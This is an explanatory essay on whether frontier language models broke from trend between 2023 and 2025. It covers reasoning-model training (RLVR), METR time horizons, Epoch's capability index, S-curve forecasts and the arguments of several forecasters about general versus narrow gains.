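# Whether frontier language models broke from trend between 2023 and 2025 or only improved on existing strengths

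## What is being compared, and what would count as a break

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, having learned from a very large body of writing which token tends to come next. OpenAI released GPT-4, the strongest such model of its day, on 14 March 2023. By December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were selling models that could fix bugs in real software and solve competition mathematics problems far too hard for GPT-4. Some researchers saw a lasting change in the speed of progress. Others saw a single improvement in training whose benefits would run out, or gains only in the kinds of work that developers had trained for. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use the word "break" for several different claims.

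### GPT-4 and the models of late 2025

The best-known results for GPT-4 came from exams written for people. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the model near the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, which was probably too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports that Martinez redid the comparison with more representative groups and put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile among people sitting the July exam and the 45th among qualified attorneys.

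GPT-4 was much weaker at coding and mathematics. It solved 31 of 41 easy problems from Leetcode, a site for practising programming interviews, but only 3 of 45 hard ones. It got 92% on a set of grade-school word problems, though OpenAI had included part of that set's practice material in the training data. On the AMC 10, a contest for younger high-school students, it scored 30 points out of 150, which is less than a blank paper earns. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 made up facts, could take in only a limited amount of text at once (its "context window"), and did not learn from experience.

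GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the three leading models at the end of 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists a perfect score on the 2025 AIME, a much harder contest than the AMC 10, and 40.3% on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems. GPT-5.2 also scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to resolve real issues in Python projects by editing the code. On the same test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% (Neowin, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5*) and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2% (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, 2025).

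Context windows had also grown. Opus 4.5's held 200,000 tokens, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025) in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, and Gemini 3's held a million. But GPT-5.2's built-in knowledge still stopped at a fixed date, which Willison gave as 31 August 2025. GPT-4's had mostly stopped in September 2021.

The table below lists the main releases in between, with scores from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The contest is the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME. The index is Epoch's overall scale of ability, explained in the last part of this section. Where Epoch tested a model at several settings, the table shows the setting with the best contest score. The scores stop at September 2025.

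| Release | Model | Reasoning model? | Epoch index | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | no | 125.7 | 1% |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | no | 126.7 | 5% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | no | 128.4 | 6% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 130.0 | 7% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | yes | 134.7 | 31% |
| December 2024 | o1 | yes | 140.8 | 73% |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 138.0 | 53% |
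| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 139.2 | 58% |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | no | 136.5 | 38% |
| April 2025 | o3 | yes | 144.3 | 84% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | yes | 149.6 | 91% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 142.5 | 78% |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | yes | – | – |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | – | – |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | yes | – | – |

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview was the first. Raschka observed in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that essentially every major developer had one by the end of 2025.

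### How developers train these models

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The developer runs the model over a huge collection of documents and, at each point, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the token that came next more probable. Most of GPT-4's exam ability seems to have come from this stage, since OpenAI found that the model did as well on average on multiple-choice questions before the later tuning as after it.

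The next stage is tuning on human feedback. People compare answers, the developer fits a scoring model to their preferences, and the language model is then trained by reinforcement to give answers that score well. This makes it much better at following instructions. It was the last stage in the published recipe for GPT-4. Andrej Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) also lists an earlier step, before the human feedback, in which the model imitates example answers. It describes the whole sequence as the stable recipe until 2025, when developers added another major stage.

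That stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or coding problems with tests, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. The best-documented version comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one problem. Each attempt is a long written solution with a final answer at the end. A program compares the eight answers with the answer key and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Three attempts get 1 and five get 0. Each attempt then receives an "advantage", for which *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) sets out the formula:

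advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The average is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.48, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets about −0.77. The update shifts the weights so that the tokens in the three correct solutions become a little more probable and the tokens in the five wrong ones a little less. This also makes the model somewhat more likely to write solutions like the three correct ones when it faces a similar problem.

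Nobody grades the reasoning itself during training. In the version that the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so an attempt that goes wrong and then recovers earns credit for every step. This may help explain why DeepSeek's model began checking and correcting its own work without being told to, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a breakthrough.

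If only one of the eight attempts had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all eight had failed, every reward would have equalled the average and training would have had no attempt to favour. The method needs problems that the model already solves some of the time and a way to check its answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16 attempts per question and 10,400 training steps.

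Reasoning models also use more computation on each answer, because they write much more before giving it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reports that accuracy rose smoothly both with more reinforcement learning and with more time on each problem. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o got 12%, while o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program picked from 1,000.

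Epoch's data show the same effect within a single model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% on the mock AIME with no extended reasoning, 47% with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens, and 58% with up to 64,000. A score therefore depends on both the model and its token limit. OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at its highest available setting for the results above, so a comparison with GPT-4 combines the effects of better training and a much higher token limit per question.

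### Three claims that go under one name

A break in trend, strictly defined, is a lasting change in the rate of progress on a stated measure. A one-time gain is a rise in level, or a period of faster growth, after which progress returns to its earlier rate or a slower one. A change in kind is a new ability, such as learning on the job, rather than an improvement in an existing one.

A lasting break and a one-time gain can look identical for a year. Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year when a new training method arrives at month 0.

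| Month | −12 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 90 | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 120 |
| One-time gain | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 125 | 130 |
| Lasting break | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |

At month 12 the lower two rows have the same numbers, so no analysis of the index could tell them apart. At month 18 they differ by 5 points, which measurement error could easily hide. But the long-run difference is large. The index reaches 200 after ten years on the old trend, nine with the one-time gain, and five with the lasting break.

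Real data are noisier than this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tests for acceleration by fitting two joined straight lines to a series and checking whether the second is much steeper. On simulated data with no acceleration, the test gave a false positive 38% of the time on average.

A series can also speed up with no change in kind. If a model fails a task whenever it slips at any step, and has a 2% chance of slipping at each one, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles that length, to 69 steps at 1%, 138 at 0.5% and 277 at 0.25%. If developers need a year for the first halving and six months for each one after that, the length of task the model can manage goes from doubling once a year to doubling twice a year. That is a break in trend, even though the model is doing what it did before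 with fewer slips. Conversely, a model that had begun to learn from weeks of experience, which would be a change in kind, might score no higher on a test of short, separate questions.

Many forecasters extend these trends to estimate when AI will match people at most work. A lasting break moves that date far more than a one-time gain. If the work requires abilities that the tests do not measure, a change in kind matters to whether the trend leads to that point at all.

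### Two measures of progress

Any claim about a trend needs a measure that stays useful for years, and single tests rarely do. GPT-4 could already solve nearly all the grade-school math problems in 2023, while GPT-4o scored about zero on FrontierMath a year later. Two measures are designed to avoid this problem.

The time horizon is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them. METR then runs the model on each task six times and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and here falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards failure on long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses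 50%. With a fairly typical slope, a model with a two-hour horizon might complete two-thirds of one-hour tasks and one-third of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be only about half an hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, where the person is a capable newcomer to the project. The model usually finishes them much faster. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the horizon does not cover everything a person can do in two hours. METR counts only coherent work that cannot simply be divided up, so a thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task.

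Even among tasks of similar length, a model's success varies. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many tests into one scale. It borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many school exams, in which success depends on the ability of the person minus the difficulty of the question. Epoch applies the idea to whole benchmarks:

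expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's problems vary in difficulty. A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores. Two models can therefore be compared on one scale without having taken the same tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

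The formula also shows why a leap on one benchmark is poor evidence of a break. If the quantity in the outer brackets rises in equal steps, from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4, the expected score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even though ability grows steadily. The mock AIME column in the table above somewhat resembles this pattern.

ECI points have no natural unit, so they are most useful for comparing models. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, are about 24 points apart. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their version of the scale tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly closely, so a straight line on the index corresponds to a horizon that doubles at regular intervals. They also acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted,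 and worse on a test that uses images. The benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which RLVR trains directly, so a faster rise in the index after September 2024 could reflect a broad gain in ability or a gain mostly in those subjects.

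## The case that reasoning models broke the trend, and the reply that the gain was one-time

Whether the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 can last depends on why reasoning models improved so quickly. Researchers who expect a lasting break think RLVR removed a limit on earlier methods and developers will keep finding new methods of similar importance. Those who see a one-time gain think developers had an easy opportunity to improve models and have used most of it.

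### Each training method raised a ceiling

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debated whether AI that outdoes people at almost everything is likely to arrive within about five years. Demski thought the odds were even or slightly better. He began with a simple extrapolation, saying that GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023 and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from human-written text. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had put it.

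His better argument is about the limits of each training method. A model that only learns to predict text can at best match the work people produce in large quantities. Tuning on human feedback, which OpenAI added with ChatGPT in November 2022, raises that limit, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. The limit is then human judgment, though in practice it is lower, because the model trained to score answers learns that judgment imperfectly and the people giving feedback often work in a hurry.

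RLVR, which Demski dates to the arrival of o1 in September 2024, raises the limit again. A program checks the answers, so training can reward one that no person could have found. For example, a computer can instantly confirm that two 100-digit numbers are the factors of a third by multiplying them, however hard they were to find. Demski concludes that the limit is now whatever developers can test, which includes performance far above the human level.

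RLVR directly improves models only at tasks that a program can check. Demski expects some of the improvement to carry over to other tasks, because asking models to reason step by step already helped with many kinds of question before RLVR existed. Benson-Tilsen doubts that models also become more creative. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easiest to check.

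A higher ceiling also lets progress go further without making it faster. Demski's case for a lasting break therefore depends on how often new methods arrive. He counts two in the previous four years and expects more. He took the release of o1 partly as evidence that the developers could change course when an existing method stopped producing gains. He accepts that most apparent exponentials eventually level off into S-curves, or sigmoids, but writes that "so far, new sigmoids keep happening."

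Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule. At a live version of the debate, one person objected that language models probably have many unidentified weaknesses, so fixing the known ones will not be enough. Demski answered that researchers trying to make AI more capable can try again after each failure. That is a good reason to expect them to succeed eventually, but a weak reason to expect success within five years.

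### Why gains in AI research might be enough

Demski takes a further argument from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply. If language models get good enough at the programming and experiments that AI research requires, they can speed up the search for the next method, and their other abilities can catch up later. Human researchers would also have more time for new ideas once the models did the routine work. The change of method in 2024 could then cause a lasting break from trend even if the gains from RLVR ran out, because the next method would arrive sooner.

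METR has since tried to estimate this effect at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. It cited no decisive evidence on the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

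If the estimate is right, it supports the first half of the *AI 2027* argument, that AI can speed up the work AI companies already do. Benson-Tilsen's earlier objection does not depend on whether that is true. He thinks human-level intelligence requires several rare ideas that the companies are not pursuing, so tripling the speed of their current work would matter little.

Demski himself expects the period of fast progress to end. Much of the recent progress has come from rapidly growing spending on computing, and he thinks that growth cannot continue beyond about 2030 without something extreme happening. If superhuman AI has not arrived by then, he thinks the chance of it arriving in any given year drops steeply.

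### How two S-curves can look like an exponential

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, start from the same history and reach a different forecast. They treat reasoning as a second technology on top of the ordinary language model and suppose that each follows its own S-curve. Their formula for METR's time horizon is:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

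The base and reasoning terms each rise from 0 towards 1 with a model's release date, following the logistic function σ. γ₁ is the horizon that models without reasoning would eventually reach. γ₂ sets how much reasoning can add. If γ₂ is 19, fully developed reasoning makes the horizon 20 times longer. For a model without reasoning, the second term is zero, so the bracket equals 1.

The result looks exponential because reasoning multiplies base ability. In the invented example below, base ability levels off at 20 minutes and reasoning eventually multiplies it by 20.

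| Half-year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone (minutes) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Multiplier from reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Horizon (minutes) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 20 | 56 | 119 | 209 | 300 | 360 | 400 |

The horizon at least doubles in every period up to the sixth, although growth in base ability has slowed a good deal by then. An analyst who saw only the first six numbers in the bottom row could reasonably fit an exponential curve to them. In the last period the horizon grows by 11%.

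Ge and colleagues also prove a more general result for any number of S-curves multiplied together, all equally steep and evenly spaced in time. Well before its midpoint, each curve grows exponentially, by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit of time. While all k curves are in this early phase, their product grows by a factor of eᵏ per unit of time. As each curve levels off, the product's growth rate drops. Once the last curve has passed its midpoint, the product is already at least a quarter of its final value, so it can at most quadruple.

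In that idealised version, percentage growth can only slow down over time. In the fitted formula, it can also speed up for a while, because the "1 +" lets reasoning begin with almost no effect and then become the main source of growth. The formula can therefore describe both a burst of progress in 2024 and 2025 and a slowdown afterwards.

An S-curve's inflection is its midpoint, the date when the gain per month is largest. Ge and colleagues first fitted a single S-curve to METR's data and found an inflection on 6 June 2025, already in the past. They then fitted the two-part formula and found inflections on 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The two-part forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off.

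Ge and colleagues offer this as a competing hypothesis and call continued exponential growth plausible. They think the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives, and they see no guarantee that one will. Demski would largely agree about what the forecast depends on, but he expects more breakthroughs because there have already been several.

### A computing gain that can happen only once

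They expect reasoning to level off because technologies tend to improve fastest just after their introduction. Vladimir Nesov, whose analysis of AI computing clusters Demski cites, suggested a more specific mechanism in 2025. Developers at first used only a tiny fraction as much computation for RLVR as for pretraining, so they could increase it very quickly until it caught up.

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computation for pretraining and 1 for RLVR. Raising RLVR to 10 units increases the total by only 9%. Raising it to 100 nearly doubles the total. A third tenfold increase would bring the total to 1,100 units, more than five times the previous total. Once the two stages use about the same amount of computation, RLVR can grow only about as fast as total training computation.

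Nesov thought that RLVR had almost caught up for xAI's Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5. If the faster progress ended there, it would have moved the older trend forward by less than a year. Nesov also expected training computation to grow more slowly after about 2026, because companies had not firmly committed to the next, much larger generation of data centres.

*METR Time Horizons* (2026) makes a similar forecast with a larger gain. If horizons double every three and a half months for two years, they grow about 116-fold, compared with about 11-fold at the older doubling time of seven months. Models would then have horizons roughly ten times longer than at the old rate, a gain equal to about two extra years of progress at that rate. They would keep that advantage after the pace slowed, which the essay predicted would happen in 2026 or 2027.

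The essay mentions another possible cause with the same implication. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent models improved mainly by using more computation on each answer. Developers can increase that computation quickly at first, but each answer then costs more.

Some evidence from 2025 fits a modest one-time gain. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that much larger RLVR runs would raise METR's time horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Greenblatt judged that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* also noticed that the 80% horizon seemed to return to its earlier slope after o3, though from a higher level.

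The time-horizon measure may exaggerate the burst. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a slightly better model can cross that whole range. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 9 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of 56 minutes (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Models crossed much of that 2-to-30-minute range just as reasoning arrived, so part of the apparent leap may come from the tasks. But Fithian also found that going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, which makes the later gains more impressive than they look on METR's chart.

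Those later gains are a problem for Nesov's timing. If RLVR had nearly caught up by mid-2025, growth should have begun to slow within a few months. But METR's estimate rose from just under 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The catch-up may have taken longer than Nesov thought. Developers may also have made some other improvement that outsiders don't know about, since they publish little about how they train their best models.

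### Testing the single S-curve

The single S-curve can never rise above twice its value at the inflection point, because a logistic function is at half its maximum there. On the task suite that Ge and colleagues used, METR gives horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The value at the inflection on 6 June was therefore about 100 minutes, so the ceiling is about 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours.

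On 19 December 2025, before the paper's date of 9 February 2026, METR published a higher estimate on the same suite, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The data used in the fit ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model with a horizon of 173 minutes, and did not include Opus 4.5. That one estimate did not settle the matter, because its confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours and later corrected this to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is over four times the ceiling.

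METR measured these two models on a newer suite that tends to give higher estimates. GPT-5's estimate, for instance, rose 55% on the newer suite, from 138 minutes to 214. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at a little over five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so even the low end is around the raised ceiling. The estimate for Mythos Preview is about three times as high. METR's tasks cannot measure such long horizons precisely, but this test does not require an exact figure.

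Cotra, who works at METR, also gives a result that does not depend on fitting a curve. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

Errors in the human times are unlikely to make the single curve fit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Such an error would also shift the ceiling and the later estimates in the same direction.

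The curve probably failed because of how Ge and colleagues fitted it. They judged it by how well it matched the same 15 models they had fitted it to, which did not test whether it could predict new ones. They also minimised squared errors in raw time, which gives the most recent models nearly all the influence. Missing GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon by half adds about 7 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's by half adds about 7,500. The curve's shape therefore depended mostly on a few 2025 models, whose horizons happened to rise in nearly a straight line.

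METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 50% miss counts equally for every model. Measured by squared error in minutes instead, the S-curve scores 27 and METR's exponential 340, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But only the S-curve was fitted to minimize that error, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. METR had also pointed out that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of where it will level off.

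### What would refute the two-part formula

The two-part formula does better, largely because it predicts a later slowdown. In February 2026 the reasoning term was still in the steep half of its curve, so the formula predicted a rapid rise. Its forecast was almost the same as METR's exponential until July, so results from the first half of the year could not distinguish between the two.

But both forecasts were probably too low. If the horizon had doubled every seven months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it would have reached about four hours in February 2026 and a little over five in early May. METR estimated about 12 hours for February and at least 16 for May, and the newer task suite explains only part of the gap.

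The published fit also implies a rough ceiling on the horizon. The reasoning term reaches half its maximum on 6 June 2026, so the horizon can about double after that, and the base term adds a little more. The same seven-month doubling gives a horizon of about six hours by that date. That puts the ceiling at 12 or 13 hours on the older suite, or close to 20 in the newer suite's units. Mythos Preview's 16 hours or more falls between these figures, which counts against the fit without clearly refuting it.

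The formula could also fit the new results with a larger γ₂ or a later inflection. The data up to November 2025 could not determine either value, because reasoning was still on the part of its curve that looks exponential. Because the formula can be adjusted in this way, fitting the new results is weaker evidence that it is right.

The clearest test is the doubling time. On an S-curve, percentage growth is proportional to the distance left to the ceiling. Growth has fallen to half its early rate at the inflection point, so the doubling time is twice its initial length there and ten times that length at 90% of the ceiling. If the formula is right, the doubling time should already have been lengthening in the first half of 2026 and should lengthen much more in 2027. Steady doubling every four months through 2027, with no major new method, would refute the formula.

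The condition about new methods makes that test less strict than it sounds, because a defender of the formula could explain any continued growth by adding a third S-curve. AI systems that speed up AI research are an obvious candidate for that curve. Ge and colleagues could treat them as another breakthrough that will eventually level off, while Demski sees them as the way one breakthrough leads to the next. To make the forecast testable, its defenders would have to say in advance what counts as a new method.

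The base term can be checked separately, but the evidence is mixed. METR's older suite shows a slowdown before reasoning models existed. The horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 9 minutes for GPT-4o fourteen months later. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to about 22 minutes. But GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, scored eight points above GPT-4o on Epoch's index in February 2025.

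*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also found no levelling off. It used 43 benchmarks to measure the time horizon of models that have to answer without writing out any reasoning. This horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019 and reached roughly three minutes with GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. This is an imperfect test of the base term, since GPT-4o could write out some steps before answering and RLVR may have improved what GPT-5.5 can do without written steps.

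By November 2026 the predicted slowdown had not appeared in METR's published results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new evaluations, which include much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment.

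That was only five months after the reasoning term's supposed inflection. In that time, horizons would have grown about 2.4-fold if they kept doubling every four months, and about 1.5-fold if the doubling time had lengthened to eight months. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone covers a twelvefold range, so the measurements could easily miss a slowdown of this size.

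## The case that models only improved at what they were already good at

A rising time horizon does not show what kind of ability has grown. A model may handle longer software tasks because it has become more capable in general, or because its developers have trained it on more kinds of software task. Four writers defended versions of the second explanation in 2025, and their arguments are separate enough that one could be wrong without weakening the others.

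### Impressive behaviour as weak evidence

In his debate with Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a program will not be generally intelligent until somebody has found the right algorithmic ideas, just as steel does not carry traffic until somebody has worked out how to build a bridge. He thinks there are probably several such ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search that tested each design over an organism's whole life. AI researchers mostly get feedback on short tasks with clear results, so he expects them to find the abilities that those tasks reward and miss others.

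Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, so he spreads his forecast over a long period. He gives the AI companies' current work a less than 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030. By AGI he means a system that can come up with ideas for itself, which is a different test from Demski's, doing almost anything better than people can.

Benson-Tilsen argues that when a machine does something that seemed to require general intelligence, observers should become more confident both that the machine has it and that the task never required it. He says people leave out the second conclusion, which he calls the "missing update", when they treat language models' ability to converse, write and program as evidence that most of the ideas needed for general intelligence are in place.

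Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. An observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new program is generally intelligent, then sees it write a good essay. If the observer is certain that a program without general intelligence would have had only a 1% chance of doing that, the 10% should rise to 92%. A second observer is only 80% sure of this and sees a 20% chance that essays need no general intelligence at all. This observer should raise the chance that the program is generally intelligent from 10% to only about 35%, and the chance that essays need no general intelligence from 20% to about 70%.

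Demski accepts much of this. He had expected such fluent conversation to come with more understanding than it did. But he also takes seriously the simpler explanation that language models are like the first aeroplanes, and that the missing abilities will arrive as the technology matures.

Benson-Tilsen also has more direct evidence. Models did badly on truly new tasks, needed far more data than people do, and accomplished much less than a person with the same knowledge would. Demski agreed with all three points in 2025 but thought bigger models and better training might fix these weaknesses.

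### Originating an idea and copying one

Benson-Tilsen thinks language models lack the ability to originate ideas. The idea does not have to be new to the world, so someone who independently reinvents a known theorem has originated it. A child also does this by largely working out what a chair is before learning the word for it. On his account, a language model gets its concept of a chair from text by people who already had one. That text leaves out most of the thinking behind it. For example, mathematicians publish finished proofs but rarely the false starts that led to them.

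RLVR weakens the point about false starts, because a model that learns from its own attempts does not need a written record of people's attempts. Demski expects that a model that keeps improving at proving theorems will eventually have to invent new abstractions as it reasons. Benson-Tilsen can still argue that a training attempt is very short compared with the years a person may spend developing an idea.

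The two also disagreed about an experiment in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out the function's code. Demski saw a little concept formation in this, while Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a name to something it already had. Both descriptions fit the result, so the experiment could not settle their disagreement.

Demski worried that this was a "god of the gaps" argument, like crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. If "creativity" means whatever models cannot do yet, what counts as creativity can change every time they improve. He asked for a benchmark, and Benson-Tilsen answered that benchmarks use the least informative kind of task, short ones with clear criteria for success. That criticism is fair, but it leaves other people with little to check. Benson-Tilsen's position is stronger where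 he wrote down predictions, because he cannot quietly change them later.

### More tasks brought in-distribution

Gavin Leech, who writes an annual review of AI safety research, judged in *AI in 2025* (Leech, 2025) that models had become much more impressive over the year but not proportionally more useful. They got better at coding, at understanding images, at reading scanned text and at benchmarks, all of which developers had optimised for, but did not improve hugely at everything else. He thinks training mostly brought more tasks in-distribution, meaning close enough to the training data that success needs little generalisation.

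Leech divides apparent progress into four parts and guesses, with low confidence, that each makes up about a quarter.

| Part of the apparent gain | What happened | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | The model got better at many kinds of problem | Widely |
| Hidden contamination | Training data included test questions or close equivalents | On the test |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Developers optimised for a small set of fixed examples | Mostly on the test |
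| Tuning to uses | Developers used reinforcement learning on a few narrow jobs | On those jobs |

On this guess, about half the gain is useful to somebody, since a model tuned to write spreadsheets does write better ones. But only 5 points of a 20-point rise in score would reflect broader ability.

Leech later helped test the part about contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training items with the same content as a test question in different words. The usual filters miss these. They searched all the data used in the later training of Olmo 3, an open language model, and then trained models on duplicates. This raised scores on the duplicated questions and on held-out questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items that merely resembled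 the test questions had no such effect.

So a higher score on unseen questions can come from something much narrower than general ability. The experiment used open models, though, so it doesn't show how much of the progress at OpenAI or Anthropic came about this way, and Leech's 25% figure for contamination is still a guess.

Leech also lists much evidence against his own view. Models improved at least as fast in 2025 as before on the three broad measures of ability that he distrusts least. He discounts these measures because developers have strong reasons to raise any well-known score. That objection hardly applies to one of them, ADeLe, which rates models on 18 cognitive abilities, because he thinks it is too little known for anyone to have optimised for it.

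He had started using language models for real work in May 2025, mainly for searching. He thought they had become much better at following instructions, which requires working out what a person means and is hard to call a narrow skill. He also suspected that the public saw less than the frontier, because companies served cheaper versions of their models and kept some of the strongest ones private. If the companies were concentrating on automating AI research, most users would notice improvement mainly in coding.

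ADeLe offers slight evidence that progress was uneven. OpenAI's o3 scored below its predecessor on two of the 18 abilities, whereas GPT-4 and o1 did not score below theirs on any.

Demski's complaint about moving lines also applies to Leech. Leech says the mathematics that models helped with in 2025 was in-distribution "in the broad sense", because it drew new conclusions from known facts and techniques, and he adds that most mathematics probably fits that description. If so, much other skilled work may fit it too, and improvement of this narrow kind could go very far. Leech leaves that possibility open, and asks how far developers could get by putting "an insane number of things" in-distribution.

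### A bear case with predictions

Thane Ruthenis, who writes on the forum LessWrong, was more pessimistic about the models and made more detailed predictions. *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025), published in March, describes a model's abilities as covering scattered problems whose solutions appear in the training data, plus a small set of very similar problems around each. This would explain why a model can do one task and fail at a very similar one, even though any person who could do the first could do the second.

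He thinks users miss this because they do part of the work themselves. Someone brainstorming with a model picks out the good suggestions and reads sense into vague ones. Each choice is small, but he thinks models left alone would make them no better than chance.

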